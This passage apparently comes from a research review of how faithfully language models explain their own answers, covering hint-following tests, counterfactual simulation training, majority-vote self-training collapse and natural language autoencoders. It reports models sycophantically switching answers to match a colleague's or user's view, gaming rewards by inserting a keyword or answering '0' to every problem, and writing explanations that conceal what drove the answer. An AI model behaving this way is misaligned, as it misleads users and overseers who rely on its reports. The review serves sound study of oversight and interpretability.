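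A bigger weakness is that a "mention" is only a word match. In one example, the question is whether a cyclist riding down the road is fixing his bike. Qwen3-8B answered "no", but switched to "maybe" when the question included a colleague's opinion that this was the answer. After training, its explanation argued for "maybe" on other grounds and then added that the colleague's answer was correct. This earned the full reward, although a reader would probably think the model had reached its own conclusion and then found that the colleague agreed.

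Another trained model answered that Remy, who is giving directions in a hurry, needed to make sure the directions were accurate. It explained that Remy would want to be concise "without worrying about making sure they are accurate". This explanation contradicts the answer, but it also earned the full reward because it contained the inserted word, "tutorially".

### Training on measured influence

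Instead of rewarding whatever the model happens to write, researchers can measure what influenced an answer and train the model to report it.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid each word of an input in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They call explanations built from this word "pseudo-faithful", because the word is only an estimate of what mattered. They trained Tulu-2 models, which are based on Llama 2, to name the word, to blank it out, or to replace it so that the answer would change. An explanation passed their test if the corresponding edit changed the answer.

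On the sentiment of social media posts, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming the word, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing it. The 25.5% pass rate is better than it looks, because removing a single word often isn't enough to change an answer, and even the explanations built for training passed only 30.4% of the time. The gains were uneven, and on one task the larger model got worse at replacing words.

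The researchers also trained a control model on the true labels. Its accuracy on sentiment rose from 71.2% to 90.1%, but its pass rate for naming the word barely changed, from 14.0% to 14.1%, so learning the right answers had not taught it to explain its own answers. The comparison is imperfect because removing one word may be less likely to sway a more confident model, whether or not the model names the right word.

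Training on one style of explanation often improved the others. For example, a model trained to name influential words in social media posts also got better at blanking them out and replacing them. The improvements carried over to other tasks less reliably, and mostly for naming influential words.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn such explanations of itself better than other models can, a possible advantage they call privileged access. In one experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to exam questions and trained two models to predict whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what the answer would be without the hint.

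When the researchers altered the question, Qwen3-8B, trained on facts about itself, correctly predicted its own behaviour in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same facts, correctly predicted Qwen's behaviour in 58.1%, and Qwen without this training did so in only 8.9%. When the researchers instead altered part of Qwen's internal state, the figures were 64.0%, 54.1% and 5.0%.

An outside model can learn a good deal about another model's behaviour, but Qwen had a clear advantage in explaining itself. That advantage may come from being similar to the model being explained, rather than from being the same model. When describing features of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state, two closely related models scored 77 out of 100, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.

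### A reader who has to predict the answer without the hint

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a stricter test than a word match to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and give the question, reasoning and answer to a second language model. This second model, the simulator, must predict what the first would have answered without the cue.

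Mentioning the professor isn't enough for an explanation to pass. If the reasoning implies that the professor merely agreed with the model's own view, the simulator should predict the same answer without the cue, and the explanation fails if the model's answer changes. Under this test, Qwen's sentence about the colleague would probably have received no credit.

When the reasoning misleads the simulator, the first model rewrites it, in up to ten attempts, to state the cue's influence accurately. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. In one comparison, this method reached a given score about five times faster than reinforcement learning alone and worked better on new cues. It also kept the reasoning at about the same length, while reinforcement learning alone lengthened it from 137 words to 187.

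The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Before training, the simulator identified 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training, it identified 87%, and it wrongly reported such a change in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Across four datasets, a score that accounts for both kinds of error rose by 31 to 48 points. Asking a model for faithful reasoning worked much less well. On a large Qwen model, the best prompt they tried, which described the test in detail, scored 25 points lower than training.

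The training was much less successful with cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. The combined score rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, while it rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. When the second question was a broader variation on the first, for example asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. Training on cues did not help with these variations, nor did training on the variations help with cues.

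This poor transfer is a serious limitation, because nobody can train a model on every influence it might meet in use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence. Models trained to predict how various edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour improved substantially on questions with planted hints, which the training had left out.

### How much the explanations help an outside observer

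Explanations can be informative even without special training. In their simulatability test, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations raised the accuracy of other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The benefit depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, explanations closed 42.8% of the gap to perfect accuracy on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. No explanation could close the whole gap, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, explanations closed 35.6% of the gap, while an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have closed 77.8%.

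To test whether this information came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were consistently more useful, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the substitutes provided roughly 90% of the benefit. Much of the benefit to an observer therefore comes from a good account of why a model might give that answer, which another model can supply. The added benefit of a model's own explanations is better evidence of self-knowledge.

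### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

If an explanation doesn't match a model's behaviour, training can fix the mismatch by changing either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, make this choice explicit with the objective

L = λ L_behaviour + (1 − λ) L_explanation

Training adjusts only the explanation to fit the behaviour when λ is 0, and only the behaviour to fit the explanation when λ is 1.

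The researchers tested the first option on 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. The model learned to imitate flips of all the coins, but they told it the probabilities for only half of them. For 40 of the remaining coins, they then rewarded it for stating probabilities that matched its own flips.

They scored the results with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For those 40 coins, R² against the true probabilities rose from −0.40 to 0.60, although nobody had told the model the true values. Rewarding the model for explanations that matched its behaviour also made them more accurate, because it had learned that behaviour from accurate examples. If it had learned to flip a coin with the wrong probability, the same reward would have favoured reporting that wrong probability.

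The other experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rules for handling sensitive requests. One rule prohibited discriminatory content, but the model complied with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. Training the rules to fit the behaviour raised another model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. The reverse approach, which trained the behaviour to fit the rules, cut the failure rate on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%.

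That second result is valuable if the goal is a safer model. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to behave consistently with their self-descriptions, and Li and colleagues point out that a model's description of itself can be a good standard even when inaccurate. But changing the behaviour defeats the purpose of an explanation meant to reveal how the existing model works. A lender could train its model until the decisions actually depended on income. The explanation would become faithful, but the lender would have changed its lending policy without finding out that the old one depended on open accounts.

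Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour unintentionally, because the same weights produce both the answers and the explanations. Doi and colleagues mixed in some of their models' original training data to prevent this, and report no significant drop in accuracy. But their table shows that training on one style of explanation cut the larger model's accuracy at sorting news headlines from 81.5% to 59.7%. If training makes a model less certain, removing a word may change its answer more easily, so some of their improved pass rates may reflect less stable answers rather than better explanations.

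Hase and Potts also trained on answers to the uncued questions to keep those answers stable. Even so, on two of the four datasets with broader variations, the simulator improved because the answers had become easier to predict, and it improved even without reading the reasoning.

### Explaining an earlier version of the model

An explainer can also go out of date. Li and colleagues trained each explainer to describe a fixed copy of a model, so their "self-explaining" Qwen3-8B was, strictly, explaining the model as it was before training. Cheah and colleagues used the starting model to label which insertions mattered, and kept those labels throughout training. They did not measure how much the model's decisions changed afterwards. They acknowledge that some of their gains may have come from the decisions shifting towards the old labels, which would be another case of behaviour changing to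 fit the explanation.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this risk directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, using a loss with two parts:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in the model's answers

The second part limits how much the answers drift but doesn't stop the drift completely. The researchers then looked at cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. The training had included only explanations of the old behaviour, but with λ = 1, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour in 79% of these cases for exam questions with hints, 82% for judgements about personal conflicts, and 63% for refusals.

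When λ was 0, the answers drifted further and the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. On the exam questions, a λ of about 0.005 was enough to reverse this. Old labels can therefore remain useful, as long as training keeps the answers close to the behaviour the labels describe. The researchers think this closeness matters throughout training, but their experiment with different learning rates gave evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Since Cheah and colleagues didn't measure drift, their models could resemble either case.

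### Consistent outputs and what produces them

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because the tests only compare outputs with other outputs. They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might follow a hint through one internal process and use a separate process to predict that people would expect the explanation to mention the hint. The explanation would then fit the answer without coming from the reasoning that produced the answer.

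They also ran existing tests on 11 models, and the results varied widely. For one Llama 2 model on a single task, the share of explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some variation is unsurprising because the tests address different questions, but they can't all be measuring the same property well. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) still found substantial disagreement between two more recent measures.

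Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compare how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It gives a closer view of how the model uses its input, but they say it too measures only self-consistency.

The objection applies fully to Cheah and colleagues' results, which rest on changed answers and matching words. It also applies to Hase and Potts, whose simulator reads only text. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) likewise argues that an inconsistent explanation is evidence of unfaithfulness, but that a consistent one does not show how the model reached its answer.

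Even a failed test does not always mean that the explanation is wrong. An inserted word may shift the model's attention to something else in the question, and an explanation that mentions that other thing would fail despite being partly right. An explanation can also fail a test that looks for matching words because it describes the insertion in different ones.

Li and colleagues' results weaken the objection somewhat. If explaining Qwen required only general knowledge of how models respond to hints, Llama should have learned to do it about as well after the same training. Llama scored 25 points lower, which suggests that Qwen was using information about its own workings.

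Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they intervened inside the model. They took pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They copied a piece of the model's internal state from one question to the other and measured how much this changed the answer and how much it changed the explanation. They repeated this at many layers and text positions.

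The copies that moved the answer most also tended to move the explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89. In the model trained with λ = 0, whose explanations fitted its old behaviour better, the correlation was 0.527. Some correlation is expected because both the answer and the explanation depend on the content of the question. The higher figure suggests that training had linked the explanation to the process behind the answer, as a faithful explanation requires. But the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of question, and Cheah and colleagues did no comparable test on theirs.

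### When the explanation gives a bad reason

Readers can often catch errors just by learning that the model would have answered differently without a hint. They may not need to determine what happened inside the model.

Hase and Potts give the example of a woman who asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had been saving. The question ends with a cue that the user thinks it wasn't wrong. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion, argued that the act was minor, and answered "no". A word match would have counted this as a mention of the cue, although nothing in the reasoning indicated that the opinion had decided the answer.

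After training, the model concluded in its reasoning that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that the answer should be "yes". It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no". The answer is the same as before training, but a reader who wants an independent judgement now knows to reject it, because the reasoning shows that the model adjusted it to agree with the user.

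The training rewards a faithful explanation equally whether the answer is good or bad, and it doesn't aim to stop the model from following hints. It can therefore leave an error in place while making it much easier to spot. In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, the hints always pointed to wrong answers, so an explanation that credits a hint is a strong warning that the answer is wrong.

This works only if the reader recognises that the reason is bad, as the loan officer might with the nine open accounts. If the model had relied on the borrower's low income, a perfectly faithful explanation would have included that reason, and the officer would probably have accepted the wrong prediction.

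## Training runs that reward a model for agreeing with itself

A developer can train a model on questions whose correct answers are unknown by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. With a majority-vote reward, the model is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often to the same question. The reward applies only to the answers, but the training also affects explanations because it changes the reasoning the model writes before answering.

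### From a way of answering to a reward

Voting began as a way to get better answers from a finished model. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed it in 2022 in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A model's output is partly random, so it can work through one maths problem fifteen times and reach several different results. Self-consistency takes the commonest. (Parcalabescu and Frank use the same term for agreement between an answer and its explanation. Here it means agreement among answers.)

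If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that most of N answers are right is, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out,

P = sum of C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), over every k above N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. Take a question with two possible answers and fifteen samples. If p is 60%, at least eight of the fifteen are right about 79% of the time. If p is 40%, that happens only about 21% of the time. Voting moves each question further in the direction it was already leaning.

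The p in this formula is the model's accuracy on one question, not its average over a test. Suppose p is 60% on half the questions and 40% on the other half. The model then scores 50% with one sample per question, and still 50% with fifteen. Voting raises the score only if the correct answer gets the most votes more often than a wrong one does. The correct answer often wins on maths problems, partly because mistakes tend to be spread over many different results, so it can win with well under half the votes.

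In 2025, several groups turned the vote into a training reward. The model writes a group of responses to each question, a program finds the commonest final answer, and each response gets the reward

r = 1 if its final answer is the commonest one, and 0 otherwise

An algorithm makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. The best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on the questions it is about to be tested on, without their answers. In every version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so careful reasoning and nonsensical reasoning get the same reward if they end in the same answer.

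### The leading answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this process leads. They start from the usual training objective, which is the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved. For one round of votes, the best solution multiplies the probability of every response with the leading answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If p is now the leading answer's probability, it becomes

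new p = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct, so a wrong answer that starts at 60% would rise just as fast.

They claim in Theorem 1 that the leading answer's probability goes to one if the same answer wins every vote and its probability rises in every round. These conditions aren't quite enough, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below one. The conclusion follows if each round also covers at least a fixed share of the distance to that round's best solution. Real training takes one small step per round, so it converges more slowly than the formula suggests.

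According to the theorem, training also preserves how common the responses that reach the leading answer are relative to one another. If a quarter of them contained a faulty step before training, a quarter still do afterward.

Suppose a lender's language model answers "default" in 60% of samples for a borrower who repaid. Training the model on its own majority answer would raise that to nearly 100%. The error would also become harder to detect, because repeated samples from the original model would show conflicting answers, while those from the trained model would almost always match.

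He and colleagues tested this kind of sharpening on 25 maths problems, training a small model on one problem at a time. They based the reward on confidence instead of votes, and their theory covers both in the same way. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right.

### Early gains, then collapse

Training on votes can work very well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, on votes over 32 responses per question. They compared it with the same model trained on correct answers, and tested both on competition problems from outside the training sets. At its peak, vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on these problems with each of the three training sets, and with two of them it matched training on correct answers.

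The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while with training on correct answers it kept improving slowly. The vote reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. By the end, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question solves the training problem perfectly, since the model then always agrees with itself. The theorem doesn't predict this outcome because it treats each question separately, with the model settling on the leading answer to each. But a single network answers all the questions, and it can learn one answer for everything more easily than thousands of different ones.

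A developer with a few correct answers can stop training when accuracy peaks, before the collapse, and 1% of the DAPO dataset was enough to detect the peak. Training on votes recorded once from the starting model avoided the collapse and did about as well. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when easiness was judged by the size of the majority, which requires no correct answers.

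He and colleagues searched more widely for settings that would prevent the collapse. Training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps with the most stable combination they found. The number of questions mattered more. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 128 questions or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few questions without changing how it handles the rest.

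TTRL on a short test is therefore fairly safe from collapse, but the locked-in answers can still be wrong. In *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the share of responses that gave the leading answer rose much faster under vote training than under training on correct answers. Accuracy stopped improving once that share reached its ceiling, after about 125 steps. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on three maths tests.

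| Training on the test questions | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| With majority votes | 22.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| With correct answers | 62.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |

The model in the bottom row trained on the answers to its own test, so its scores are an upper limit rather than a fair comparison. The scores in the middle row are still impressive for a method that uses no answers. The gap between the two rows is widest on AIME, where the starting model was right least often, so its most common answer was more likely to be wrong.

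### Correct working followed by "0"

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every maths problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that did this with science questions.

After 846 steps of training on votes, Qwen2.5-3B was asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water. It correctly worked out that this takes 0.2 moles of sucrose, multiplied by 342 g per mole to get 68.4 g, and then gave its final answer as 0. Another question was about the top speed of a wheel that a constant torque turns against friction. The model reached the correct formula, the torque divided by the friction constant, but its final answer was again 0. All the sampled responses to each question agreed on 0, so they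 all earned the full reward.

Jiang and colleagues' distilled medical model had the opposite problem, with better answers and worse reasoning. In both cases, training rewarded one part of the response, and the other part didn't change in the same way. Here the reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could change its answer without changing its reasoning. These two illustrative responses show that correct reasoning can survive the collapse, but not how often it does. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the reasoning turned to noise as well.

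The working is an unfaithful explanation of the answer, since nothing in it leads to 0. But it would pass a counterfactual test that only checks whether an explanation mentions whatever changed the answer, because nothing in the question changes the answer any more.

A person would spot this failure at once, because "68.4 g" followed by "0" looks absurd, and could take the right answer from the working. The same collapse would be harder to notice with yes-or-no answers. For example, a lender's model that ended every assessment with "default" would look right for every borrower who defaulted.

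Rahman and colleagues found that vote training produced lasting gains only in a model that already specialised in maths. The others collapsed or got worse. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers before this training begins. They call this faithfulness, but their test has a language model judge whether the reasoning justifies the answer, not whether it caused the answer. A small Llama model improved under vote training if they first trained it on 43,500 maths problems with full reasoning and correct final answers, but not if they used the same problems with only the final solutions.

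Zhang and colleagues tried to include the reasoning in the reward. Their method, CoVo, splits each response into steps and checks which of the sampled final answers the model rates most likely after each step. A response gets a higher reward if its steps point to its own final answer early and consistently. The gains over plain voting were small. On MATH-500, for instance, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with CoVo and 67.8% with plain voting.

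CoVo might discourage a model from starting to append the answer "0" to sound reasoning. But if every sample already answers 0, there is only one candidate answer, so CoVo's formula counts every step as pointing to it and gives the response the maximum consistency score. CoVo adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the answers varied, but the model being trained is still the judge.

### Why wrong votes can still help

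It is hard to see how votes could double a model's accuracy on new problems if they only strengthen what it already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this difficulty comes from looking at one question at a time. Training computes a small adjustment to the network from each question, adds up the adjustments from a batch, and applies the total. In most of their measurements, a question's own responses accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and the result depends on how the wrong votes in a batch add up.

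Suppose 100 questions each push the network one unit. The total is 100 units if they all push in the same direction, but only about 10 if the directions are unrelated, because most of the pushes cancel and the total grows with the square root of their number. Wilson and colleagues find that the adjustments from correct labels partly share a direction, presumably because good reasoning has something in common across problems. The errors from wrong votes share almost no direction, so in a large batch the adjustments from correct labels outweigh them.

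They tested this by computing the total adjustment that different rewards would produce for the same responses. An alignment of 1 means that, on average over many questions, a reward pushes the model in the same direction as correct labels would. An alignment of 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the reward pushes the model away from the direction correct labels would.

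| Reward, for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Responses with the wrong reward | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The value above 1 is due to sampling error. The two middle rows have the same error rate and differ only in the pattern of errors. Across five models, the alignment for majority votes was 1 within the margin of error.

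The benefits also showed up in training. In the first batch for a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the combined adjustment still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of 66 hard test problems that the starting model's majority had gotten wrong, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would change.

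In a more extreme example, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, often by a clear margin, and trained the model on its own votes. The model became fixed on wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on two other maths tests went up.

This is a good reason to think that a wrong vote need not teach a model something false. But on MATH-500, majority accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of vote training, compared with 84.5% for training on correct answers. Doubling the number of questions per batch didn't close the gap. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors from successive steps point slightly in the same direction, so over a long run they may build up faster than random errors would.

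Their runs are much shorter than the ones that collapsed, which lasted hundreds of steps, so the results can be compatible. Scattered mistakes cancel at first. But answering "0" to everything repeats the same mistake on every question, and once that answer starts to win votes, a larger batch only reinforces it. The same would be true of a lender's model that rates everyone with many open accounts as risky, because its errors about those borrowers all come from one bad rule and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

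Wilson and colleagues report that votes recorded from the starting model are nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produce far less of the useful adjustment. This is hard to reconcile with the good results that Shafayat and colleagues got from recorded votes.

### When a question locks in

The theorem by He and colleagues assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which won't hold on a close question. Even when the model prefers one answer by 60% to 40%, the other wins about one in five votes of fifteen samples each, and a few such wins early in training can put it ahead permanently.

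Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. In their simplest case, each answer has its own score, and training raises or lowers each score separately. If two answers are close at the start and well ahead of the rest, then for small training steps,

chance that the runner-up wins ≈ P( Y > gap / (σ √η) )

Y is a random number from the standard bell curve. The gap is the difference between the two answers' starting scores, η is the size of a training step, and σ measures how much noise the votes add during training. If the gap is zero, each answer has an even chance.

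In a simulation of one question with eight samples per vote, the answer that started in second place won in 30% of runs. By the formula, steps a quarter of the size would cut that to about 15%. Smaller steps make the result depend less on luck and more on the model's initial preference, which helps only if that preference was right.

In a real network, the answers don't have separate scores. An adjustment that makes an unpopular third answer less likely can also make one of the top two less likely, if the network produces that answer and the third in similar ways. The second-placed answer can then be more likely to finish first than the current leader. When Hwang and colleagues left this effect out of their formula, it fitted the results only if they treated the training steps as 12 to 40 times larger than they were.

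With the spillover included, the researchers could forecast which answers would win before training began. They used multiple-choice questions and three models from two families, and counted a question as locked once one answer reached 95%. Their simulation used only measurements of the untrained model, but it predicted the winning answers better than a standard statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. On the sets they continued to train for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked, and none changed its answer afterwards.

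The forecast predicts which answer will win, but not whether it is right. A developer could still use it to find the questions whose outcome is close to a coin toss and ask people to check those first. The method covers only single-letter answers with no written reasoning, so it doesn't yet apply to the maths training in which most of the collapses occurred.

### Keeping other answers alive

Developers often try to prevent lock-in with exploration, any addition to the training that keeps a model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, show that the strength of exploration has two thresholds. The model always settles on a single answer below the lower threshold, and its answers stay spread out above the upper one. Between the two, the result depends on how strongly the model favours one answer at the start.

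They derive exact thresholds for the strength of a pull towards giving all n answers equal probability, using a simplified reward equal to the chance that another sample agrees. The lower threshold is 1/n and the upper one is n / (4(n − 1)), so with ten possible answers they are 0.10 and about 0.28. Between the two, the pull needed to prevent lock-in grows as the leading answer's probability rises to one half. A weaker pull is therefore enough if it begins early.

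Another method is a bonus for rare answers. Near collapse, a group of G samples typically has G − 1 votes for the leading answer and one for something else. Suppose the bonus is c times the logarithm of one over an answer's share of the votes. The lone dissenter gets c log G. Each of the others gets 1 for agreeing, plus c log(G / (G − 1)). The dissenter comes out ahead when

c > 1 / log(G − 1)

which is the threshold that Hwang and Hwang report. For 16 samples it is about 0.37. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by how much they vary, and a bonus added after this division has to be two to three times larger. A developer who overlooked the difference could add a bonus that looks adequate and still see the model collapse.

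They also prove a limit on exploration that treats all answers alike. It keeps the answers in the same order of probability, so it can preserve a correct answer that few samples give, but it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. Their experiment with TTRL on MATH-500 is consistent with this. A bonus above the threshold prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 responses was correct, but a single response was less likely to be correct than with plain TTRL.

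Preserving a minority answer helps only if something else can pick it out later. Ma and Zhang (2026) studied this in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, using three models and 150 competition problems. They started from a majority vote over 16 responses to each problem. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from all 16. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Running programs to work out the answer corrected more errors than it introduced, probably because the computer does the arithmetic unaffected by the model's bias toward a particular result.

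### Agreement between a statement and its opposite

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for consistency inside the model, whereas voting compares its written answers. They hoped to recover knowledge stored in a model even when its output is wrong.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It records the model's internal state for each and trains a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the state and gives a probability that the statement is true. Writing p(yes) and p(no) for the two probabilities, training makes this quantity small:

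[ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]² + [ the smaller of p(yes) and p(no) ]²

The left-hand part requires the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to one. The right-hand part stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 50%, and neither part uses correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to give wrong answers, so in those cases the model's internal state contained more accurate information than its output.

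But other properties besides truth have this structure too. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true gets exactly the same score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the objective perfectly. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Its probabilities would always add up to one and show no uncertainty, but they would have nothing to do with the right answers.

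The proof applies to any probe, but a simple probe can detect only properties that the internal state represents in a simple way, and truth might still have been the easiest of these to find. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the text and looked at what the probes learned. In one experiment, they gave a model film reviews together with the opinion of someone called Alice about whether each review was positive. The probes tended to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment.

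## Audits of explanations trained to reconstruct a model's internal states

A natural language autoencoder turns a model's internal state into a few short paragraphs of English, whereas the probes in contrast-consistent search turn it into a single probability. Researchers can read the English description without first deciding what to look for. The autoencoder's verbalizer writes the description, and its reconstructor estimates the original state from that description alone.

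### From a state to text and back

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method at the AI company Anthropic in May 2026. It takes one of these lists, h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed request to describe a vector, with h inserted where the numbers for an ordinary word would go, and writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a second copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z but not the original text, and outputs its own list of numbers, r(z). Training makes this loss small:

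E[ ‖h − r(z)‖² ]

The part in brackets is the squared distance between the two lists. The loss has the same form as the agreement objective for copying a model's answers, but its target is the internal state.

The reconstructor can be trained in the ordinary way because its output can be compared directly with h. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

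The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would leave.

Suppose the lender's language model has mistaken a reliable borrower for a likely defaulter. If its internal state represents the borrower as a bad risk, the reconstructor will recover that state more accurately from "likely to default" than from "likely to repay", so the reward favours describing the model's mistake. But the loss depends only on the reconstruction from the whole description, and no sentence is scored separately.

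### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require the explanation, z, to be in English or to mean anything. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

Training now begins with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, reads snippets of text and summarizes what a model would probably be using to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the internal state h, and the reconstructor learns to produce h from the summaries. The warm start alone gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

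A penalty keeps the text readable during joint training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes it as comparing the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word with the ones it had after the warm start. The penalty grows with the difference, so training favors a new way of writing only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty.

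The fluency therefore comes from the warm start and the penalty, and is not evidence that the description is accurate. The summaries were guesses by a model that had read the text but had no access to h. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which verbalizers with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility.

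### Anthropic's case for the method

Anthropic's best case study concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, and often before the prompt contained any obvious cue. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Those examples are strong evidence because they exist independently of the verbalizer.

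The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit", according to the description. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's state. The next line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

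Adding a vector made from text about mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the state to match, the model gave more odd numbers than after a random adjustment, even though the edit didn't specify which numbers to produce. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

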